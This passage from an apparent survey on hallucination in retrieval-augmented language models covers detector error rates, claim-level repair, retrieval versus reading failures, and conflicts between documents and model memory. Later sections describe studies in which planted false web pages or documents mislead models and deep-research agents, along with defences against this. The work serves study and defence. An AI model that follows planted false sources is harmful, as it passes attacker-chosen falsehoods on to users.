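One objection to outside checks is that they also fail. Most checks on ordinary text use a hallucination detector, which is usually another language model that compares an answer with its sources. Some detectors do well on standard tests. The detector in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checked each name and number in answers by Llama-2 13B against the retrieved text. When it scored one good and one bad answer, it gave the bad one the higher risk score about 88% of the time.

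A detector can miss bad answers or flag good ones. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and a cheaper Perplexity model that returns only a verdict and a probability. On answers that should follow a supplied document, the mean of each model's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones was the same, about 83%. But GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of bad answers and flagged 28.8% of good ones, while Perplexity's model missed 31.5% and flagged 3.2%.

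The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain an unsupported claim.

| Detector | Bad answers caught | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 47 | 3 | 274 |
| Perplexity's model | 34 | 16 | 30 |

With GPT-6 Sol, a reviewer would read 321 answers to find 47 bad ones. With Perplexity's model, the reviewer would read only 64, but a third of the bad answers would reach users. Using both would help less than their separate error rates suggest, because they were both wrong on 4% of the answers, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

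Perplexity's model caught 96% of answers with at least three unsupported passages but only 57% of those with just one. This weakness is serious because a single error in an otherwise sound answer is also the hardest for readers to notice. GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of answers with one unsupported passage. However, across all the error types Liu and colleagues tested, it was at least 90% confident in 69% of its mistaken verdicts, so its confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts need rechecking.

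Detectors also do much better on planted errors than on those models make naturally. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most bad answers and raises few false alarms. A detector they had fine-tuned scored 0.996 on a set in which researchers had told a model to write false answers, but about 0.67 on two sets of natural errors. No detector reached 0.7 on natural errors, and scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the source texts were longer than 5,000 characters. The detectors used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, so current ones probably do better.

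A detector that works for one model may fail for another. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored answers by how closely their sentences resembled the retrieved passages. On average, good answers from Llama-2 models scored slightly higher than hallucinated ones, but for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, the hallucinated answers scored higher. At least one false answer from GPT-4 got a perfect score because its wording closely matched its sources. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a broader comparison of detectors, also found that their performance depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answer.

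Detectors can still narrow down what people have to read. *HalluPeer* (2026) covers 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, and experts had identified hallucinations in 20 of them. A fine-tuned detector flagged 272 reviews, including all 20, but with so few cases this shows only that it misses fewer than about 14% of such errors. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged only about three others.

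### Repairing answers claim by claim

Once a detector has flagged an answer, the system can withhold it, pass it to a person or try to repair it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested repair on 916 flagged answers. Software split the answers into claims, and a language model checked each claim against the source. The researchers then compared deleting the unsupported claims, replacing them with text from the source, and having a model rewrite them.

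One claim was that a woman had been arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the prison term. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting kept the prison term and dropped the date. Rewriting could also go wrong, as when the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu.

Deletion kept 64.3% of the text overall, and rewriting kept 80.1%. According to one judge model, deletion reduced the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points and rewriting reduced it by 28. The reductions were 26 and 21 points with a second judge, and only 4 and 2 with a third. Deletion produced the larger reduction with all three judges, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The judges also flagged hallucinations in most of the answers that human annotators had found clean.

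The claim-checking model caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but 60% of the claims it flagged were not marked as unsupported by human annotators. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers in the set. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the edited answers were still useful to readers. The system also repairs only the answers that a detector selects. The detector missed 203 of the 943 bad answers in the full test set, so the system left those unchanged.

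## Do models stay faithful to the right document?

The case for retrieval depends on how models use the right document once they have it. If errors come mostly from missing documents, better search should remove most of them. But if models also misread or embellish the documents they receive, some errors would remain even with perfect search, and fine-tuning or outside checks would have to address them.

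Consider again the lawyer who asks a chatbot what notice a tenant must give. The answer can go wrong in four ways:

- The search misses the lease.
- The search returns the notice clause, which refers to a schedule for the length of notice, but not the schedule itself.
- The model receives the right clause along with the same clause from the lease on the flat upstairs, and uses the wrong one.
- The model uses the right clause, which requires three months' notice, but adds that the tenant must send it by registered post, which the lease doesn't require.

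A missing lease or schedule does little harm if the model replies that it can't find the answer. It is harder to notice when the model mixes up two leases or adds a detail that isn't in them, because it had the right text and may cite it.

As an invented example, suppose the search finds the lease 97% of the time and the passages then include everything needed 95% of the time. Suppose also that the model relies on the right lease 97% of the time and adds nothing 90% of the time. The chance of a complete and faithful answer is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 80%. Perfect search would raise the first two figures to 100%, but the result only to about 87%.

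### The search misses the document

Search is more likely to fail when a collection contains many similar documents. Two leases from the same landlord may share nearly every sentence and give the address only on the first page. Once software has split them into passages, the notice clause from the wrong lease matches the question just as well as the clause from the right one does.

Markus Reuter and colleagues found in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) that search systems often took passages from the wrong legal document. Adding a short summary of the whole document to each of its passages greatly reduced these errors, because every passage then carried some information about where it came from.

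But a product can fail to answer even when its search succeeds. Do Rosario and colleagues recorded the passages each commercial product retrieved, where the product made them visible, and checked whether they contained the answer. In pilot runs, a third of the failures of CustomGPT.ai's product were refusals to answer even though the retrieved passages contained the answer.

### The passages don't contain the answer

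When a search does return passages, the model has to judge whether they contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2025), by Hailey Joren and colleagues, calls a set of passages sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer from those passages alone. The answer doesn't have to be true, so if the question is which club Bernardo Silva plays for, an outdated page that names Manchester City would count as sufficient.

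This definition separates two kinds of error that an ordinary accuracy score combines. A wrong answer means the model used the passages badly if they were sufficient, and that it should usually have declined to answer if they were not. Larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did very well with sufficient passages but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the passages were insufficient. Smaller models made errors or declined even when the passages were sufficient.

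Passages that lack the information needed to answer a question can be worse than no passages. Gemma, an open model from Google, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no passages and to 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. Without passages, it mostly declined to answer. Text on roughly the right subject seems to have made it much more likely to answer.

Joren and colleagues also tested a remedy that combined the model's confidence with a judgement of whether the passages were sufficient to decide when the model should decline to answer. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. The improvement is modest, partly because declining whenever the passages are insufficient would also discard many correct answers, since a model can sometimes fill a gap from memory or make a good guess from partial information.

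The commercial products that Do Rosario and colleagues tested in August 2026 faced the same problem with the 18 questions whose answers were missing from the products' documents. The researchers asked each of these questions three times. The last column of the table covers the other 982 questions and is calculated from the overall abstention rates.

| Product | Answered when the answer was absent | Correct among those answers | Declined when the answer was in the documents |
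|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (17%) | 6 | about 10% |
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 (22%) | 6 | about 2% |
| Google | 53 of 54 (98%) | 33 | about 0.2% |

The three products gave 74 answers to these questions, and 29 (39%) were wrong. On the whole test, only 2–3% of each product's answers were wrong. The 18 questions made up less than 2% of the test but accounted for about a fifth of the errors by Google's product.

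CustomGPT.ai's product answered the fewest of these questions, but it also declined about one in ten questions that its documents could answer. OpenAI's product answered nearly as few of these questions and declined far fewer of the answerable ones. With only 18 of these questions, the difference between 17% and 22% could easily be chance. OpenAI's product also scored highest when the researchers subtracted points for each wrong answer and each answer to the 18 questions, at every penalty they chose from 1 to 9 points.

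The researchers told Google's and OpenAI's products to rely on the documents and gave them a phrase for declining, but they didn't give CustomGPT.ai's product this instruction. Google's product answered almost every time despite being told how to decline. However, it ran on a lightweight Flash model, and all three products ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Stronger models with more reasoning might have detected that the fact was missing.

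Partial information seems to cause similar trouble in a model's memory. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about artworks and research papers that didn't exist and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real item leaves enough traces in the training text to make a guess worthwhile, but too few to make it reliable.

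### A similar passage gets in the way

Even when the right passage reaches the model, the other passages can reduce accuracy. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Florin Cuconasu and colleagues found that language models became less accurate when given additional passages that were on the right subject but lacked the answer. Randomly chosen passages did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it. Search engines select passages that are similar to the question, so the ones they return without the answer are the kind most likely to confuse a model.

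Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but it also gives the model more similar passages to mistake for the right one. A system that retrieves the notice clauses from ten leases will probably include the right clause, but the model then has to pick it out from nine others with almost the same wording.

The position of a passage matters too. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 20 related passages with each question, only one of which contained the answer. The model answered about 76% of questions correctly when the useful passage came first, 54% when it came tenth and 63% when it came last. With no passages at all it answered 56% correctly, slightly more than when the useful passage was in the middle.

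These models are old, and current ones probably handle long inputs much better. But the results explain why developers use a reranker to order passages as well as to choose them. They also mean that a developer who only checks that the prompt contains the right passage will overestimate how well the system works.

### The model adds details

The best evidence on added details comes from HalluHard, a test that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. The researchers generate two follow-up questions after the first answer, so each conversation has three turns. In every subject except coding, the model must cite a source for each factual statement.

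To mark an answer, software takes five claims from it, searches the web for the cited sources, and checks their full text, including PDFs, to see whether they support the claims. This is much stricter than checking that a link works. For each model, the researchers checked up to 1,500 claims on each of the three subjects that need citations. For coding, they counted a whole response as a hallucination if it included a false installation step, import or function call.

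The table shows the share of claims (or of coding responses) that contained a hallucination.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
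| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. But GPT-5.2-thinking did no better with search on legal cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with it on coding. The small increases in both could be due to chance, but improvements as large as those on medical guidelines would have been clear.

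HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, so these percentages don't mean that a third of what the models wrote was false. The rates without search are so high because a model must then recall both the fact and a source for it from memory. An unsupported claim is still a serious fault for a lawyer or doctor who relies on the citation.

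Fan and colleagues separated wrong references from unsupported content on the research questions. A claim can have both faults, so the figures overlap.

| Model | Wrong reference, no search | Wrong reference, with search | Unsupported content, no search | Unsupported content, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

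Search removed about four-fifths of the wrong references from both models' answers. It removed only 30% of the unsupported content from GPT-5.2-thinking's answers and 65% from Claude's. With search, a typical error was therefore a real paper cited for something it doesn't support. Such an error is harder to catch than an invented paper because checking that the paper exists doesn't reveal it.

Fan and colleagues think this happens because a paper's title appears all over the web, while its detailed findings usually appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model could therefore find the right paper, see only its title and perhaps a summary, and fill in the details from memory.

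The choice of sources probably also explains much of the gap between the two models. Claude Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT-5.2-thinking more often retrieved research papers. Claude's rate may be lower partly because it chose sources that were easier to read, even if a researcher would have preferred the papers. The lower rate therefore doesn't prove that Claude reads more carefully.

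On questions that required citations, models hallucinated more in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer appeared again later. The model receives the whole conversation before each reply, so its own mistakes become part of the text it works from. On coding tasks, the hallucination rate fell in later turns, apparently because the questions became narrower, such as how to fix one function.

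### Summarising a supplied document

HalluHard still tests both finding a source and reading it. A summarisation test removes the search by giving every model the same text. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has run a public leaderboard of this kind since 2023 and launched the current version in late 2025.

The current test has more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. The prompt tells the model to use only the information in the passage, draw no inferences, and keep the summary to at most 20% of the original length. If the text isn't good enough to summarise, the model should reply with a set sentence. The articles aren't public, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

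At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These rates cover only the summaries each model produced, and Vectara reports refusal rates separately. Hallucination rates were higher for longer and more technical articles.

The low rank of the more capable models is surprising, because capable models generally did better on HalluHard. One possible reason is that summarising needs little outside knowledge, so a model that knows more can add more that isn't in the document, with little benefit to the summary. Reasoning models may also break the prompt's rules by drawing conclusions that the text suggests but doesn't state. Some readers might find those conclusions useful, but not someone who needs to know exactly what a contract contains.

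The rates are per summary, so part of the increase for longer articles may be because their summaries contain more claims. A rate of 10% per summary could mean that well under 1% of claims are unsupported.

Vectara's own automatic judge, a model called HHEM, produces all of these scores. It rates each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara sells this model and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hallucination remains a problem. The scores may still be accurate, but that interest is a reason to want independent checks.

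Errors by the judge matter most when the true hallucination rate is low. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. A model that hallucinates in 3% of its summaries would get a measured rate of about 7%, and one that hallucinates in 10% would get about 12.5%. The second model hallucinates more than three times as often, but its rate on the leaderboard would be less than twice as high. If the judge also wrongly flags one model's style of writing more often than another's, their order could change.

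In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues at Vectara and elsewhere describe the original leaderboard and a second judge, FaithJudge, which they built because of the limitations of existing detectors. FaithJudge is a language model that receives other models' summaries of an article, in which people have marked the hallucinations. It can then compare a new summary of the same article with those mistakes.

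The annotators of these examples were mostly specialists in hallucination detection, and they concentrated on summaries about which automatic detectors disagreed, so the examples cover many of the hard cases. But the method needs human annotations for every article, which makes it difficult to apply to thousands of new documents. Its judgements are also still automatic, even though they are based on human ones.

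### Stronger models and better reading

Advocates of retrieval can reply that many of these failures come from weak models and poor tools. On HalluHard without search, the average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. The models in that test are also about a year old. An obvious next step is to let models open PDFs and read the whole paper, so they should fill in fewer details from memory.

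More reasoning has a less consistent effect. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of its claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. For Claude Opus 4.5 the rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Higher effort led both models to cite more sources, and Fan and colleagues point out that longer, more detailed answers create more opportunities for error.

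Some newer models do very well at recognising that a document lacks the answer. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) reports results from 204 questions about a metric that didn't appear in a long document. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, never invented evidence. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. Even if real questions resemble those in the test, a perfect score on 204 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. The test also covers only one way a model can add unsupported content.

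Several of these tests are also hard by design. HalluHard requires detailed claims about specialised subjects, with a citation for each. The 18 questions with absent answers are a tiny part of their test. On familiar subjects that the web covers well, OpenAI found errors in only about 1% of the claims its model made with browsing switched on. People should therefore not expect a 30% error rate when they ask a chatbot simple questions, such as what the capital of Peru is.

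This is a good reason not to treat HalluHard's averages as the error rates of ordinary use, but a much weaker defence of retrieval in law, medicine and research, where people often need precise details from documents that few others have discussed. For a private collection, such as a law firm's leases, there may be nothing on the web to correct a misreading. Difficulty alone also can't explain the gap between finding the right reference and supporting the content, because search helped much more with finding the reference than with supporting the content on the same questions.

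### An experiment that could settle it

None of these tests fully separates bad search from bad reading on real questions. A better experiment would take a few thousand questions from, for example, a law firm, after lawyers had identified the document that answers each one. The same model would then answer every question under four conditions:

- with the firm's ordinary search
- with the right document supplied in full
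- with the right document and several close look-alikes
- with the right document after someone has removed the passage that contains the answer

People would check every claim against the full text and record when the model declined.

Advocates of retrieval would be right that the remaining problem is search if the model made almost no errors when given the right document, and few when the researchers added similar documents or removed the answer. If the model still added details that weren't in the document or answered without support, better search alone could not make it reliable. Repeating the experiment with newer models would show whether those errors were disappearing or levelling off.

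The acceptable error rate would depend on the use. Vectara's leaderboard is the closest existing equivalent to giving a model the right document in full. If the limit were one wrong answer in 1,000, the leaderboard's lowest error rate at launch, 3.3%, would be more than 30 times that limit, although some of the flagged summaries may have been false alarms.

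## What do models do when the retrieved document is wrong?

When a retrieved document is wrong, a model that follows it faithfully repeats the error. But if the model relies on what it learned in training instead, it ignores documents that would have corrected it.

Suppose a model learned in training that Bernardo Silva plays for Manchester City. While he still plays there, a search returns a gossip site claiming that he has signed for Barcelona. Later he moves to Real Madrid, and a search returns a report of the transfer. Both documents contradict what the model learned, but only the second is correct, so always following the document or always relying on training would give the wrong club in one of the two cases. To handle both, the model needs other evidence, such as whether other pages agree.

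*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,000 questions with and without Google results. The two answers conflicted on 19.2% of the questions. In those conflicts, the model's memory was right 47.4% of the time and the documents 52.6%, so always trusting one or the other would do little better than choosing at random.

The right policy also depends on the task. A lawyer asking about a lease wants to know what that lease says, however unusual it is, while someone asking who was prime minister wants the correct name. Researchers therefore score the same behaviour in opposite ways. In one example from *FIDES* (2026), a method for keeping models faithful to their documents, the model's answer without the document is Winston Churchill, and an edited passage implies Anthony Eden. FIDES treats Eden as the faithful answer, but a test of factual accuracy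 would count it as an error.

### Replacing a right answer with a false one

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a false passage makes a model give up a right answer. They asked each question without documents and kept those the model got right. They then took a passage that supported the right answer and edited one statement so that it supported a particular wrong one.

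Each model answered under two instructions. The first told it to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they seemed wrong. The second let it use the documents when helpful, but told it to prefer its own knowledge if they conflicted with well-known facts. For one question, the right answer was *Tomb Raider* and the edited passage supported *Uncharted*. Llama-3-8B switched to *Uncharted* under the first instruction and kept *Tomb Raider* under the second.

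The misleading rate is the share of previously correct answers that the model replaces with the planted answer. Switching to a different wrong answer doesn't count. If a model gets 800 questions right on its own and gives the planted answer to 160 of them after reading edited passages, the rate is 20%.

The fifteen systems were seven large models that developers offer online, four small open models, and four search agents, which are models trained by reinforcement learning to run their own searches. The researchers switched off live search and supplied the passages themselves. These are the misleading rates on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the false statement in the passage.

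| System | Told to put documents first | Allowed to prefer own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Average of seven large models | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Average of four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Average of four search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The position of the false statement also mattered. Under the first instruction, the search agents averaged 44% when it was in the middle of the passage and 52% when it was at the end. Their training may have made them rely on documents, but they differ from the other systems in more than training, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

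GPT-5.6 did about as badly on questions from American medical exams. It answered 912 of 1,000 correctly without documents. When given an edited passage, it replaced about 195 of those correct answers under the first instruction and 89 under the second.

The rates were higher under the first instruction partly because it told the models to follow documents that looked wrong. Even so, GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer only a fifth of the time, and a lawyer who wanted to know what a document said might count many of the cases where it didn't as the failures. The rates under the second instruction are a better measure of poor judgement, and under that instruction GPT-5.6 still abandoned one right answer in twelve.

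These rates apply only when the passage is false. If one passage in 100 were false, GPT-5.6 would lose fewer than one in 1,000 of its right answers at a rate of 8.3%.

### Does obedience correct more errors?

Putting documents first might still be worthwhile if it corrected more of a model's own mistakes. With unedited passages, each group's average accuracy under the two instructions differed by at most half a point, but the large models already knew most of the answers.

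Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a separate audit on 500 trivia questions with compressed versions of two small models. They measured how often edited passages led a model to replace an answer it had got right by itself with a wrong one, and how often accurate passages corrected an answer it had got wrong.

| Model | Outcome | Own knowledge allowed | Documents first | Change in points (95% interval) |
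|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful replacement | 50.5% | 64.5% | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) |
| Llama-3-8B | Useful correction | 72.4% | 70.4% | −2.1 (−5.1 to 1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful replacement | 54.2% | 63.8% | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | Useful correction | 72.9% | 73.0% | +0.1 (−1.5 to 1.8) |

Harmful replacement clearly rose. The audit did not establish any gain in useful correction, though the intervals include gains of less than two points. A developer building a trivia assistant on these models would have little reason to tell them to put documents first.

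But the audit measured replacement and correction on different questions, and it tested correction only with accurate passages. Trivia answers also rarely change, so a model's memory is more reliable for them than for a footballer's current club.

### Planted documents

False documents can enter a collection by accident, or someone can plant them. Anyone can publish a web page, and many people may be able to edit a wiki or add files to a company's shared folder. Search software selects text for relevance without checking whether it is true, so someone who plants a page can influence an answer without any access to the model.

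In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated thousands of articles about invented worlds, so that models couldn't answer from memory. When they added a single false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%.

Accurate articles were still available, and GPT-5 could search without limit. But it searched barely more than it did without the false article, averaging 6.6 searches and page reads per question instead of 6.5. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%. That sample was small, but it suggests that the other articles contained enough evidence to reject the false one. GPT-5 is an older model, and current ones may do better.

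### Training on bad passages

One remedy is to train the model on passages like these. This resembles adversarial training, but developers usually use ready-made bad passages, whereas the min-max objective of adversarial training requires searching for the worst ones. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), Ori Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. About 1,000 examples were enough for a model to become robust to irrelevant passages and still use relevant ones well.

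Irrelevant text is less of a problem than false text. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a false passage on the subject of the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points for every model and task tested. Irrelevant passages changed accuracy by at most 6 points, apart from one drop of 19.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents Knowledgeable-R1, a method for handling retrieved text that is relevant but false. For each training question, the model writes some answers without the document and others with it. The method treats the answers from memory as possible replies to the question and document together, and rewards whichever answers are correct. When the answers from memory do better, training makes them more likely even with the document present. When the answers that use the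 document do better, training favours those, but it reduces the penalty on answers from memory so that the model doesn't stop using its memory altogether.

On one set of questions with false passages, a model trained this way got 37.3% right, compared with 8.1% for ordinary retrieval, 19.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning with documents, and 25.8% for answering without documents. The paper reports no loss of accuracy when the documents were fully accurate. The trained model still missed most of the questions with false passages, probably in large part because it had never known the answers. For the same reason, the approach can't help with private documents.

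Training on false passages can also have the opposite effect. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses ConFiQA, the dataset from the test just described, to make a model rely more on its documents. The effect depends on whether training rewards the true answer or the document's answer, so developers have to decide which to reward before they start.

### Letting the user choose the policy

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, leave that choice to the user and don't retrain the model. At each token, their method compares the probabilities the model gives in response to the user's full prompt (*p*<sub>user</sub>), when told to follow the document (*p*<sub>doc</sub>) and when answering from memory (*p*<sub>mem</sub>). It then calculates

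*p*<sub>final</sub> ∝ *p*<sub>user</sub> × (*p*<sub>doc</sub> / *p*<sub>mem</sub>)<sup>λ</sup>

A positive λ favours the document and a negative one favours memory. The sign depends on the user's instruction and on how confident the model is in each source. If the two sources agree, λ stays near zero.

Suppose that, with the user's prompt, the model gives the document's answer a probability of 60% and the remembered answer 40%. These probabilities are 90% and 10% when the model follows the document, and 20% and 80% when it answers from memory. Setting λ to −0.3 lowers the probability of the document's answer from 60% to about 34%, while setting λ to 0.3 raises it to about 81%.

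On questions with false documents, the method raised accuracy by up to 65.4 points over ordinary retrieval. It also preserved or improved the models' ability to follow documents when users asked them to. Its main drawback is extra computation, because each token requires five sets of probabilities instead of one. Users must also know when to be suspicious. The document was always false in the conflict questions, so the results don't measure how often the same suspicion would make a model reject a true document that corrects an outdated memory.

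### Comparing sources before answering

Wang and colleagues' method, Astute RAG, prompts the model to compare what it learned in training with the retrieved documents. The model first generates a short passage from what it learned in training, or nothing if it has no reliable information. It then groups the generated and retrieved passages that agree, identifies conflicts and discards irrelevant text. Finally, it proposes an answer from each group and chooses the one it rates most reliable.

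One question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage named Zachary Levi, but four retrieved documents named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee.

Astute RAG raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the 1,000 questions from 55.5% with ordinary retrieval to 61.7%. It chose the right side in about 80% of conflicts. Conflicts made up 19.2% of the questions, so it chose wrongly on about 4% of all questions, whereas always following the documents would have been wrong on about 9%. Astute RAG processed less than 5% more text and lost no accuracy when the search results were good, so it has smaller drawbacks than many other improvements.

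These were ordinary search errors, however, not planted passages. Comparison works if errors are scattered and the truth appears in several places, but it can fail if several pages copy the same mistake or the model learned that mistake in training. Unlike certified voting methods, Astute RAG gives no guarantee against even one planted passage.

Later methods also leave many errors. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) estimates how strongly sources conflict. On 1,000 questions whose documents contradict the model's memory, its hallucination rate was 38.5%, compared with 72.1% for ordinary retrieval and 49.2% for Corrective RAG, the older method that grades passages before using them. *ConflictRAG* (2026) classifies conflicts between documents but returns to the fixed rule of following the documents whenever they disagree with the model's memory.

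### Ranking sources by reliability

Another option is to keep bad documents from reaching the model. Tamber and colleagues' adversarially trained search models resist text inserted to raise a page's score. But a well-written false article about Silva's transfer is relevant to a question about his club, so training a search model to judge relevance doesn't teach it to reject the article. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) instead trains a ranker to prioritize documents that help a model reach the right decision despite a false premise in the question.

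Judging a source by its apparent authority offers little protection when that appearance is false. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave false documents to research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the document appeared to come from a leading institution and in 8% when the source seemed minor, so scepticism about minor sources evidently helps. Moving a false document down the search results made almost no difference to the open-source agents in the study.

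Zhu and colleagues also tried telling one of these agents to verify important claims, which lowered adoption from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the underlying model. Checking the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. Using both defences worked best for two of the three models, but with the third, adoption was 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The claim-by-claim check searched the same collection, so it could find the false document again.

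The agents' models could recognise these falsehoods. The researchers had kept only documents that five models, including all three used in the agents, identified as misleading when asked to check them. The agents still adopted the documents' conclusions during longer research, so checking each document separately before the agent uses it might prevent some of these errors.

### Measuring correction and replacement together

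*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) argues that current methods remain biased towards either the retrieved documents or the model's memory. To refute this, a method would have to make the model correct more of its wrong answers using accurate documents and replace fewer of its right answers with errors from inaccurate ones, on the same set of questions. Improving one at the expense of the other would only change which errors the model makes.

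Facts that change over time would allow such a test. Researchers could take two versions of a model, one trained before Silva's transfer and one trained after, and ask both for his current club. They would give the older version an accurate page, and it should change its answer to Real Madrid. They would give the newer version the same page with the club altered, and it should keep Real Madrid as its answer. Neither version should be told whether its page is accurate.

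Advocates of training or source comparison would need to show, across thousands of such questions, that their method improves both results over ordinary retrieval. They would also need to repeat the test with several false pages that agree, because an attacker who can plant one page can often plant more.

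## Does fine-tuning teach a model the limits of its knowledge?

Advocates of fine-tuning say it can teach a model to recognise what it doesn't know, while critics suspect it mostly teaches the model to decline certain kinds of question.

Suppose developers train a model to say "I don't know" when asked for the birthday of a minor footballer. The model may learn to check whether it can recall the date, or it may learn to answer "I don't know" to any question about a minor footballer. Either lesson would produce good results on a test about other minor footballers. But a model that had learned only the second lesson would still invent details when a lawyer asked about an obscure court case, and it would withhold the few minor footballers' birthdays it did know.

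### Training on new facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model less reliable about what it already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time, using short questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is. They sampled 170 answers to each question from the model and counted a fact as new if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of new facts.

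The model learned the new facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. When half the training facts were new, its accuracy on other questions peaked at 43.0%, after it had learned most of the known examples but few of the new ones, and fell to 38.8% once it had learned them all. When all the training facts were new, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on the facts the model had known best.

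A simple equation fitted these results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*N*

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and *N* is the share made up of new examples it has learned. Learning a new example lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. The effect was smaller on kinds of fact that were missing from the training set.

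Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the new half with "I don't know". The model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of the whole test right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% at the earlier peak. This version also kept its accuracy when training continued.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model's accuracy on facts it had known well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts. When they added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

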